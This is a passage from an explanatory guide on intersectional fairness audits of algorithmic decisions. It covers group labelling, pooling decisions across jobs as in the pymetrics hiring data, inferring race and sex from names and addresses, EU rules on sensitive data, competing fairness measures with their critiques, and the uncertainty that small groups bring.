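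Wang and colleagues trained each algorithm on data from the same people, using three sets of labels. One set treated Asian Pacific Islanders as a single group, another separated Asians from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and the most detailed had more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. They evaluated every model on the most detailed set, regardless of which labels it was trained with, by measuring the largest difference in true positive rates between any two of those groups.

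Training on the most detailed labels did not always produce the smallest gap. On the travel task, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues achieved the best result, a gap of 0.03, give or take 0.01, when it used only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, learning the quirks of a few people, or that some groups are similar enough that combining them helps. They found no reliable way to predict which labels would work best.

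A developer who merges groups in training still needs a detailed evaluation to find out whether merging helped the people in those groups. The experiment provides little evidence about very small groups, because Wang and colleagues first removed any group with fewer than 300 people or with fewer than 30 people in either outcome class.

The category "Other" needs similar care because it can consist mostly of one group. Wang and colleagues cite research on the 2000 US census in which 97% of the people who chose it as their race also identified as Hispanic. They compared three ways of handling the category in training: keeping it as a separate group, reassigning each person in it to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving those people out. Keeping it separate often worked best for predicting employment, but reassignment worked better for predicting income with two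 of the algorithms. Reassignment is hard to defend in an audit because it replaces people's own answers with a guess. Wang and colleagues warn that it could, for example, put a non-binary person into a gender group they do not belong to.

### Which decisions to count together

An auditor also has to choose the unit of decision. A hiring platform can be audited as a whole, by employer or by job, and the choice can determine whether a disparity is visible. The clearest evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which also estimates that equal recommendation rates would have advanced about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates.

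The data come from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games. They cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of other people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest.

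When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier analysed pooled data and also found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

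Bommasani and colleagues then separately examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule for that group and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 82 had adverse impact, as did 47 of the 883 they could test for Asian applicants. The positions with adverse impact were often popular, and they received 26% of all applications from Black people.

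Pooling hid the disparities because high rates in some positions offset low rates in others. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose overall rates for men and women could still be equal. Grouping positions by occupation did not solve the problem. At that level, a group's ratio fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering.

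They also tested race and sex together, in an appendix.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of tested positions | Share of the group's applications going to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 17 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| All Black applicants | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 56 | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 71 | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| All Asian applicants | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Asian women | 57 | 6.7% | 19.6% |
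| Asian men | 45 | 5.2% | 19.5% |

Bommasani and colleagues describe the results for race and sex together as similar to those for race alone. That is accurate for the share of positions with adverse impact, but the share of applications sent to such positions is much higher when race and sex are combined. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 26% for all Black applicants when only race is checked.

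Part of this increase arises because the best-treated combination of race and sex usually has a higher selection rate than the best-treated race, which lowers the ratios even if race and sex do not interact. Still, an auditor would find the disparities only by analyzing each position separately. Checking only sex would have revealed almost no disparity, and neither would combining race and sex in the data pooled across positions, where the selection rates were 53.0% for Black women and 58.3% for white men.

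Separating the positions leaves fewer applicants in each analysis, and more than half of the 1,746 positions could not be tested for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well people would have done the jobs, so the data cannot show whether the differences in selection were justified.

The job is usually the right unit for a question about employment law, because the Uniform Guidelines assess selection procedures job by job. An auditor looking for the cause of a disparity might instead group decisions by model, since 42 of the pymetrics models served positions at more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to let an auditor merge a vendor's data from several employers. A tool could therefore pass the city's test on pooled data even if some jobs have large gaps.

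### Asking people and linking records

Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data, and sex for 52%, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to fill in the missing values. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact, since they could not count affected people who had not reported their race or test positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the totals, but the selection rates are less certain because the people who answered may have fared better or worse than those who did not.

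Self-report is usually the best source, because people know their own identity better than an observer does. Its quality depends on who answers and which options they are given. The pymetrics form used US racial categories, although the applicants came from many countries and the most common city in the data was London. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) lists alternatives that include recording how a person appears to an observer and predicting their attributes statistically. *Gender Shades* used observation, with a dermatologist labelling skin type. Observation suits a test of face-analysis software, which also works from appearance, better than a test of a bank whose staff never see the applicant.

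An auditor can also link the file to records that already contain the attribute. North Carolina's voter register, for instance, contains names and self-reported race. But linking by name can fail more often for some groups. *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, by Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues, uses 8.7 million records from that register to study how differences in names, and in the errors people make when recording them, can lead to more missed matches for minority groups. Women who change their surname on marriage are also harder to match. Dropping every unmatched record could therefore remove minority women at an especially high rate, so auditors should compare the match rates of intersectional groups before comparing their outcomes.

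### Inferring race and sex

When self-reports and linked records are unavailable, auditors often infer race from a person's name and address. The best-known method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the probability that a person with a given surname belongs to each racial group, according to census figures, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

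The last term is the share of a racial group's whole population that lives in the area. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that 0.02% of all Black people and 0.005% of all white people live in a certain area. Someone with that surname in that area then has an 80% probability of being Black, because Black people are four times as likely as white people to live there. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another.

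Auditors commonly turn the probabilities into labels by choosing the most likely group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Of the people it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black by their own account. Xin and colleagues treat this figure as the accuracy for Black voters, but according to their counts, the method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

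Xin and colleagues then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when race was self-reported and $3.42 higher when it was inferred. Using inferred race slightly shrank the gap with white voters for the other two groups, from $3.55 to $3.32 for Hispanic voters and from $2.04 to $1.77 for Asian voters.

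Mislabelling mixes the groups, which tends to shrink gaps. Xin and colleagues calculate that mixing alone would have cut the gap for Black voters to $1.71. The gap grew instead, because both the inferred race and the premium depended on the address. The method is more likely to label a Black person white if they live in a mostly white area, and such areas tended to have lower premiums. The people it labelled Black were therefore concentrated in areas with higher premiums. This effect is probably stronger here than in most audits, because the premiums varied only with ZIP code, age and sex.

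Inferring sex from first names can work very well in one population and badly in another. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* reports that two commercial tools had error rates of about 2% among doctors in Switzerland and substantially higher rates in a multinational sample. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* checked eight tools, four for gender and four for race or ethnicity, against the self-reports of 19,924 scholars. *What's in a Name?*, the researchers' summary of that study, reports that Chinese women were misgendered 43% of the time and that Black people from highly educated families had their race misclassified 80% of the time. A tool's average accuracy therefore does not reliably indicate its accuracy for an intersectional group.

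### How errors in two attributes combine

Suppose an auditor has to infer both the race and sex of the employer's 1,000 applicants. Each inference is right for 80% of people in every group, and the errors are independent of each other and of the employer's decisions. Both labels are then right for only 64% of people (0.8 × 0.8).

The auditor labels 64 of the 100 Black women correctly. The same label also goes to 56 white women whose race is wrong, 24 Black men whose sex is wrong, and 16 white men for whom both are wrong. Only 64 of the 160 people labelled as Black women, or 40%, are Black women. Their selection rate is a weighted average of the true rates:

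(64 × 30% + 56 × 48% + 24 × 48% + 16 × 50%) ÷ 160 = 41%

| Group | True number | True selection rate | Number with this label | Selection rate by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 50% | 340 | 49.3% |
| White women | 350 | 48% | 310 | 47.5% |
| Black men | 150 | 48% | 190 | 47.2% |
| Black women | 100 | 30% | 160 | 41.0% |

The true ratio of Black women's selection rate to white men's is 0.60. With inferred labels it is 0.83, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule. The inferred labels also overstate the number of Black women who applied by 60, which makes the result look more reliable than it is.

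Errors can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the employer selects exactly half of each group, but favours applicants from the north of the city over those from the south. Fifty Black women live in the south, where it selects 15 of them, and 50 live in the north, where it selects 35. The inference tools label 40 of the southern women correctly and the other ten as Black men. In the mostly white north, they label only ten of the women correctly and the other 40 as white women. If selection is unrelated to the errors within each district, the auditor sees 50 Black women, of whom the employer selected 12 from the south and 7 from the north, a rate of 38% instead of the true 50%.

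The auditor also sees 390 white women with a selection rate of 52%. The ratio is therefore 0.73, and the employer fails the four-fifths rule even though it selected every group at the same rate. With the same labels, the employer would pass on race and sex alone, where the ratios would be 0.91 and 0.98.

Errors unrelated to the decisions could not have caused this, because an average of equal rates is the same rate. But an auditor who has only the inferred labels cannot check whether the errors are related to the decisions. The best remedy is to ask a sample of people for their race and sex and compare their answers with the inferred labels, separately for each intersectional group and each outcome. Without such a sample, reporting a range of possible gaps is safer than reporting a single estimate. Xin and colleagues describe earlier research that calculates every gap compatible with the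 available data.

### Legal limits on sensitive data

Auditors often infer protected attributes because the law restricts what an organization may ask. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, but its rules generally bar them from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages, where another law requires it. Xin and colleagues describe how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used inferred race in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans and in several later cases, and how this led critics to question whether such estimates could support serious penalties. Some insurance regulators now expect companies to use similar methods. Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both contemplate inferring race when an insurer does not have it.

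European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. An auditor comparing older women with younger men therefore faces fewer restrictions than one comparing Roma women with other women.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or market them under their own name, to use special-category data to find and correct bias when strictly necessary. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in Article 4a. The exception now also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, such as employers, and both providers and users of other AI systems and models. These additional organizations may rely on it only for biases likely to harm health and safety,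 damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for bias.

Anyone using the exception must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough for the task.
- The organization limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with a record of that access.
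- The organization does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Some of these conditions complicate intersectional audits. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an outside auditor from receiving the file, so the auditor may have to write the analysis and have the company run it. Deleting the data makes it harder to check months later whether a repair has lasted. Because an organization may use only the data it strictly needs, it would probably have to justify each special-category attribute it adds to a combination. A documented history of harm would help justify an attribute, but wanting to test every possible combination might not be enough.

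The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The same regulation postponed until 2 December 2027 the main requirements for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, but according to the recitals, the exception is available earlier so that companies can prepare. A European employer can therefore already use ethnicity data to audit a hiring system if it meets the conditions and can obtain the data lawfully.

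## Choosing a measure that covers many groups

An auditor who compares two groups has one gap to report. Four groups make six pairs and 32 groups make 496, so auditors and researchers usually summarize the groups' rates in a single number. The choice among common measures can change how serious a disparity appears and which group appears worst off.

### Four summaries of the same table

The employer with 1,000 applicants selects 50% of white men, 48% of white women, 48% of Black men and 30% of Black women. Its overall selection rate is 47%.

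The simplest summary is the highest rate minus the lowest, which here is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. Wang and colleagues used it for true positive rates in their census experiments. A variant compares each group's rate with the overall rate, which gives 0.17 here. Wang and colleagues point out that this variant tends to pick out minority groups, because the largest group has the most influence on the overall rate.

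The worst ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest: 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. This extends the comparison behind the four-fifths rule to every group at once. Gohar and Cheng describe a version that works with any measure of performance.

The size-weighted score comes from Kearns and colleagues, who call the condition they build on it subgroup fairness:

score = group's share of all applicants × |overall rate − group's rate|

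A group's score is its share of applicants multiplied by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. Black women make up 10% of the 1,000 applicants, and their selection rate is 17 percentage points below the overall rate, so their score is 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.017. At the overall rate, the employer would have selected 47 Black women instead of 30, and those 17 missing selections are 1.7% of all applicants. The auditor calculates the score for every group on a list and takes the highest as the score for the system.

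Differential fairness, from Foulds and colleagues, takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' chances of a given outcome. The score is the largest such logarithm across all pairs of groups and all outcomes. The employer's extreme selection rates are 50% and 30%, which give ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51. The extreme rejection rates are 70% and 50%, which give ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34, so the employer's score is 0.51. Equal rates give a score of zero. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to a score of 0.22 if the auditor considers only the favourable outcome.

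| Measure | Sex alone | Race alone | Race and sex together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| Worst ratio | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Size-weighted score | 0.0135 | 0.0155 | 0.017 |
| Differential fairness | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

When the auditor moves from race alone to race and sex together, the largest difference more than doubles and differential fairness almost triples. The size-weighted score rises by only a tenth, from 0.0155 for all Black applicants to 0.017 for Black women. Black women are 17 points below the overall rate, compared with 6 points for Black applicants as a whole, but they are a much smaller group, which nearly offsets the wider gap in the score. An auditor who used only the size-weighted score would see little reason to look beyond race.

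Differential fairness is often the worst ratio on a logarithmic scale, so a ratio of 0.60 becomes a score of 0.51, the natural logarithm of 1/0.60. The two can differ when most people receive the favourable decision, because the score also compares rejection rates, and the ratio between two low rates can be large. At the imaginary university that Foulds and colleagues use to illustrate Simpson's paradox, the worst admission ratio is 0.74, which would give a score of 0.30. But the university rejects 31% of one group and 7% of another, so its score is 1.51. Including rejections is useful if they are rare and harmful, but readers need to know which outcome produced the score.

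The logarithm is infinite if an employer selects nobody from a group. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to each group's counts of people selected and not selected. With a constant of 1, a group of ten people with no selections has a rate of 1/12, or about 8%.

All four summaries also work with true positive or false positive rates if the auditor knows the true outcomes. For predicted probabilities, researchers instead use multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list.

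### The dispute over weighting by size

Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size so that an auditor can rely on the results for a very large number of groups. A list of thousands of groups will include many with only about ten people, whose selection rates are mostly noise. Multiplying the gap by the group's share of the sample shrinks both the gap and the noise. In a sample of 1,000 people with an overall selection rate of 47%, the typical chance error for a group of ten is about 0.16 (16 percentage points) in its selection rate but about 0.0016 in its weighted score.

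They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the measured score of every group on the list is within a certain margin of its true score. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the margin is

√( ((d₁ + d₂) ln *m* + ln(1/δ)) / *m* )

where *m* is the number of people in the whole sample, and d₁ and d₂ describe the complexity of the set of possible classifiers and of the rules that define the groups. The size of the smallest group does not appear. Foulds and colleagues prove a similar bound for unweighted rates, but their *m* is the number of people in the group itself. They accept this as the price of removing the weight, since an auditor then needs a reasonable amount of data on each group.

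Foulds and colleagues remove the weighting by group size because it understates unfairness to small minorities. In one of their examples, a system gives the favourable decision to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its size-weighted score is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the score is 0.007, although its members fare just as badly. Differential fairness is ln 8, or 2.08, in both cases. On the Adult census data, they found that size-weighted scores tended to rise with group size, so a small group would rarely determine the score for the whole system.

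Another part of their evidence is weaker. They calculated a Gini coefficient, a common inequality statistic, to measure how unevenly each measure's group scores were spread across the population. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.15 for differential fairness and from 0.26 to 0.38 for the size-weighted score. They take the lower figures to mean that differential fairness gives groups more equal influence. But that evenness partly results from the scoring method, which rates each group by its distance from the group furthest from it, so no group can score less than half the maximum.

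The choice of measure also affects what developers fix. Foulds and colleagues trained neural networks on the Adult data with a penalty for one measure or the other. With no penalty, the differential fairness score was 1.65, the size-weighted score was 0.041, and accuracy was 83.9%. Penalizing differential fairness cut the scores to 0.43 and 0.006 and lowered accuracy to 81.1%. Penalizing the size-weighted score cut them only to 1.33 and 0.026, with accuracy at 83.5%. However, these fairness scores were calculated from the models' predicted probabilities. When calculated from yes-or-no decisions, the differential fairness score fell only from 2.12 to 1.60 with its own penalty, so one group was still about five times as likely as another to receive some outcome. An auditor should calculate the measure from the decisions people receive.

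Kearns and colleagues and Foulds and colleagues disagree partly because they address different tasks. Kearns and colleagues want to catch discrimination that someone could hide in any of a vast number of subgroups. Foulds and colleagues consider two or three attributes and between 4 and 32 groups, for which an auditor can often get enough data. For a table of race by sex, Foulds and colleagues have the better argument, because the auditor can list every group and report the uncertainty of each rate instead of discounting the small groups. Weighting groups by size is easier to justify when there are too many to list.

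### Three tests for a measure

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three tests for any measure of intersectional fairness. The first, minimal justice, requires that the standard not be lower for some groups than for others, especially for groups with a history of discrimination. It does not require giving those groups extra weight. The largest difference, the worst ratio and differential fairness pass this test because they apply the same standard to groups of any size.

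The size-weighted score fails to protect small groups. If one group is a tenth the size of another, its gap can be ten times as wide for the same score. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would not reach the limit. The employer could reject everyone in a group of ten applicants, and the group would score about 0.005, less than a third of the score for Black applicants as a whole.

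A measure passes the test of consistent conceptualization if its formula applies the underlying idea of fairness without exceptions. Himmelreich and colleagues find that differential fairness passes because it applies equality to every pair of groups, and the same reasoning covers the largest difference and the worst ratio. They find that a measure by Molina and Loiseau fails because it can count a system as fair when a small share of people face severe discrimination. They do not apply this test to the size-weighted score, but it seems to fail for a similar reason, since it requires equality and then largely discounts inequality that affects small groups.

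The last test, incentive compatibility, requires that a measure neither discourage data collection nor reward deliberate errors. To illustrate the first requirement, Himmelreich and colleagues describe a model that is right for 15% of a small group and 85% of people overall. If the group is 1% of the data, its size-weighted score is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more records until the group is 20% of the data, the score rises to 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 (misprinted as .014 in the paper), although the model is no less accurate for anyone. Overall accuracy would fall as the group grew, which would lower the second score to about 0.11, still about 16 times the first.

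The same incentive applies to recruitment. If the employer discouraged half the Black women from applying and selected 15 of the 50 who still applied, their size-weighted score would fall from 0.017 to 0.009. The other three measures would not change.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested the effect on standard datasets by retraining models with between 10% and 100% of the records for one small group. In the Adult data and a bank's marketing data, the group's score rose as they added records, whichever small group they chose. It also mostly rose in data on medical spending and *Titanic* passengers. When they added records for everyone, the scores stayed level or tended to fall. The size-weighted score therefore discourages collecting the extra data about a minority that an auditor often needs, but it doesn't discourage larger samples in general. The researchers calculated accuracy partly on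 people the models had trained on, so the accuracy figures are unreliable, but this matters little here, since the group's growing share of the data was probably the main reason the scores rose.

With the other three measures, the incentive depends on chance. More data will probably narrow the measured gap if chance has made it wider than the true one, as often happens in a comparison of many small groups, and will probably reveal a gap that chance has hidden.

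All four measures can reward deliberate errors when an auditor applies them to selection rates. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could equalize its selection rates only by refusing good borrowers or accepting bad ones. Comparing true positive rates avoids this problem, because the lender could equalize them by approving every good borrower in both groups. Foulds and colleagues defend selection rates by arguing that past disadvantage can affect the recorded outcomes, so a decision that matches those outcomes is not necessarily fair.

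Himmelreich and colleagues also sketch an alternative based on whether every group gets enough, rather than whether all groups get the same. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for each group, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For Black women's selection rate, the range is about 22% to 38%, and both ends are the lowest among the four groups. A cautious auditor would report 22% as the level that every group probably reaches, while a lenient auditor would report 38%, the highest level the data do not rule out.

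An employer cannot improve either figure by treating the better-off groups worse. An employer with less data can get a higher lenient figure, because a smaller sample usually has a wider range and so a higher upper end. In tests on 18 datasets, however, the lenient figure tended to rise as the researchers added data. The approach suits accuracy better than selection rates, because an employer with few vacancies may be unable to offer every group a reasonable chance.

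### What happens when an auditor drops an attribute

The differential fairness score for race alone or sex alone cannot be worse than the score for race and sex together. Foulds and colleagues prove this using the averaging argument already given for the worst ratio, which shows that merging groups cannot raise the highest rate or lower the lowest.

1. For one outcome, such as selection, the largest logarithm for any pair of groups is the logarithm of the highest rate minus the logarithm of the lowest. For the employer, this is ln 0.50 − ln 0.30 = 0.51.
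2. When the auditor drops sex, groups of the same race merge, so the highest and lowest rates stay where they are or move closer together. Since a higher rate always has a higher logarithm, the difference between the two logarithms cannot have grown. For the employer, it falls to ln 0.491 − ln 0.408 = 0.18.
3. The same is true for rejection and any other outcome. The score is the largest of these differences, so it cannot have grown either.

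The largest difference has the same property, for the same reason.

Adding an attribute can make results look fairer under the size-weighted score. On COMPAS, Foulds and colleagues calculated a score of 0.0656 for gender and 0.0604 for gender and race together. On Adult, the score was 0.0434 for gender and 0.0431 for gender and nationality together. Differential fairness worsened in both cases, from 0.93 to 1.32 on COMPAS and from 1.03 to 1.15 on Adult.

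The size-weighted score can fall because splitting a group also splits its weight. Suppose the employer selected 44% of women and 49.5% of men, whatever their race. Women as a whole would score 0.0135, but white women would score 0.0105 and Black women 0.003. The published drops apparently arose because the researchers scored only full combinations. Kearns and colleagues' definition lets an auditor list all women alongside Black women. Adding groups makes the list much longer, but it cannot lower the highest score on the list.

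Combining departments is different from dropping an attribute, because a university can meet some level of differential fairness within every department and still fail to meet it overall. Foulds and colleagues state a theorem to the contrary, but their proof fails because it divides the terms of two sums by amounts that vary between departments. Suppose one department admits 90% of its applicants and another admits 10%, with no difference between women and men in either. If nine in ten men apply to the first and nine in ten women to the second, the university admits 82% of men and 18% of women. An auditor who finds parity within every job should therefore still check the combined figures, and then ask why groups apply for different jobs.

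### What a worst-case number leaves out

The largest difference, the worst ratio and differential fairness depend only on the highest and lowest group rates. Wang and colleagues give the example of three groups with true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The largest difference is 0.7, and it would still be 0.7 if the middle group's rate were 0.6. Swapping the labels "Black women" and "white men" would not change it either, so it does not show whether a disparity follows a familiar pattern of disadvantage.

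The order in which groups rank matters even when gaps are small, because the disadvantages can add up if many systems each put the same group slightly behind. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict income for Black and white women and men in California. The largest difference in true positive rates was 13.9 percentage points for the ordinary model. Four of the five fairness algorithms reduced it to between 2.8 and 6.7 points, and the other increased it to 18.2. Yet with every algorithm, the group with the most high earners in the data ranked above the group with the fewest, on average over five runs.

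Wang and colleagues suggest also reporting how closely the ranking of groups by true positive rate follows their ranking in the original data. In one comparison, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues had the smallest maximum difference between groups, but a simpler method that reweights the training data did best on the ranking measure. But a difference of a tenth of a point affects a ranking as much as one of ten points, and the order of groups with similar rates may be due to chance.

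The worst ratio also does not show how many people a gap affects. A group with a ratio of 0.60 could have ten members or ten thousand. Molina and Loiseau's measure addresses this by estimating the share of the population that faces more than a given level of unfairness. It has the flaw that Himmelreich and colleagues identify when used as a pass mark, but it is useful as extra information. The size-weighted score is useful in the same way, because it works better as a measure of how many selections a group has lost than as a standard of fair treatment. An auditor can report both the employer's ratio of 0.60 and the shortfall of 17 selections, since they measure different aspects of the same problem.

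A gap can also close because the better-off group does worse, which philosophers call levelling down. If the employer selected 30% of every group, the largest difference, the size-weighted score and differential fairness would all be zero, and the worst ratio would be 1, its best value. But the employer would select 170 fewer people, and no Black woman would be better off. Because the worst ratio can improve while the worst-off group gains nothing, it does not capture the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making that group as well off as possible, although Gohar and Cheng link the two.

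In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) discuss this problem for models that predict a quantity, such as income. Their measure compares the errors for the best- and worst-predicted groups, and can give more weight to the values that matter most to users. They warn that a model trained to minimize this gap might make larger errors for the best-predicted group. They therefore train the model to minimize the sum of the errors for every other group, so that raising the best-predicted group's error brings no benefit. Their measure is still a gap, however, so a model trained some other way can improve its score by levelling down.

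How much this matters depends on whether the favourable decision is scarce. If the employer has exactly 470 vacancies, selecting 17 more Black women means selecting 17 fewer other people, so equalising the rates unavoidably lowers the rate for white men. Accurate medical diagnoses are not scarce in this way, and making them less accurate for one group does not help another. For decisions like diagnosis, the auditor should report the worst-off group's rate along with the gap, because the gap can narrow without anyone being better off.

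### Equal rates and the meaning of intersectionality

Some critics object to comparing rates across combinations of attributes at all. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Kong (2022) argues that the approach rests on a misunderstanding of both intersectionality and fairness. She says that intersectionality is mainly about how systems of oppression such as racism and sexism combine, and that researchers have reduced it to how attributes such as race and sex combine. Equalizing the error rates of face-recognition software, for example, leaves in place the hiring practices and working conditions that she thinks led to datasets with few Black women.

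Kong is right that measuring a gap does not explain what caused it. But an auditor needs to find a disparity before anyone can investigate its cause, and Kong's argument itself starts from the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. Foulds and colleagues also take oppression into account. They prefer equal selection rates because they think differences in measured merit often result from unfair treatment, such as the effects of poverty and racism on students' grades. They disagree with Kong mainly about whether equal rates are an adequate response to oppression.

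Kong also describes a dilemma about where to stop dividing groups. Thirty binary attributes produce more than a billion groups, most of them empty or nearly so, and dividing further eventually leaves only individuals. But stopping earlier, she argues, is arbitrary, which is the fault researchers set out to correct. Limiting an audit to groups with enough data makes this worse, because oppression may be the reason a group is small in the data. Limiting it to legally protected attributes leaves out people the law does not yet protect.

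Kearns and colleagues agree that nobody can require parity for every possible group. If auditors could define groups after seeing the errors, they could find any imperfect classifier unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix the rules for defining groups in advance, though someone still has to choose those rules. A choice based on documented harm or consultation can be disputed, but it isn't arbitrary. A gap for Black women is still real if the auditor has missed another for disabled Black women. An analysis of systems of oppression would also have to start with some systems and leave others for later.

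Kong's point about unrecorded categories is harder to answer. She cites the scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, on their experience with airport body scanners. The operator has to choose "male" or "female", and either choice can cause a false alarm. An auditor cannot compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers if the system has no category for them. Collecting different data might help, but a better formula would not.

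Kong's most direct challenge to parity is an example of admissions to a graduate programme in philosophy, with 30 white men and 3 Black women among the applicants. Admitting one in three from each group would mean ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that this reproduces the existing imbalance in a field where, according to a 2018 survey, Black people earned 1.1% of doctorates, compared with 8.8% in all subjects. She suggests that a fair system might admit two or all three of the Black women. All the measures described here would then show a gap in the Black women's favour.

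The example shows that a selection rate depends on who applies, so an auditor should look at the applicant pool as well as the decisions. It does not show which rates would be fair. Whether someone agrees with Kong will depend on whether they think admissions should correct for past exclusion or hold every applicant to the same standard. US law also limits her remedy, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. Kong calls equal distribution among subgroups "a step forward", though not enough to make a system fair in any deeper sense.

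A wider review supports part of her account of the research. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) checked 30 AI papers related to intersectionality for six themes from the social theory. It found complexity, which includes having many subgroups, in 97% of the papers, social inequality in 83%, social context in 57% and power in 53%. These shares are generous, because a paper needed to address only one of several questions about a theme to count. On relationality, which concerns the connections between social structures, 60% of the papers addressed at least one question, but only 7% addressed three or more. The percentages are also rough, because the papers came from a Google Scholar search and 19 of them required only one person's assessment.

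A paper can leave out the history of racism and still provide a useful way to detect a gap, so the review does not show that the measures themselves are faulty. Ovalle and colleagues' stronger point is that researchers can equalize rates without asking whether anyone should use the system, though they do not reject subgroup fairness outright. They criticize work that tests fairness methods on predictions of reoffending because, in their view, the task itself supports an unjust system of policing and punishment. Finding equal error rates in such a tool does not answer that objection. It would be more accurate for an auditor to report that the rates are similar across race and sex than to call the tool "intersectionally fair".

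## Telling a real gap from chance in small groups

The employer with 1,000 applicants selects 30 of the 100 Black women and 440 of the 900 other people. The selection rates are 30% and 48.9%, a gap of 18.9 percentage points. The employer clearly selected Black women at a lower rate, but it is harder to tell whether its process puts them at a disadvantage, and so would probably do it again, or whether the women who applied this time were unlucky.

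To answer that, the auditor estimates how far chance alone typically moves the gap. For two groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, this standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the employer's gap is 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so here it runs from about 9 to 28 points and excludes zero. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new applicants, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the true rates were equal, is about 0.0001.

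Now suppose the auditor has only a tenth of the data, with the same selection rates.

| | 1,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Black women selected | 30 of 100 | 3 of 10 |
| Others selected | 440 of 900 | 44 of 90 |
| Gap (points) | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Standard error (points) | 4.9 | 15.4 |
| 95% interval (points) | 9 to 28 | −11 to 49 |
| p-value | 0.0001 | 0.22 |

The gap is the same in both audits, and so is the ratio of the two rates (0.61), so the four-fifths rule gives the same result. But the second interval includes zero, running from a gap of 11 points in Black women's favour to one of 49 points against them. The smaller audit therefore provides almost no evidence either way about whether the employer treats Black women equally.

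Most of the uncertainty comes from the small group. If the smaller audit had 9,000 other applicants instead of 90, the standard error would fall only from 15.4 to 14.5 points. An auditor who wants a clearer answer needs more records of Black women.

### Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing

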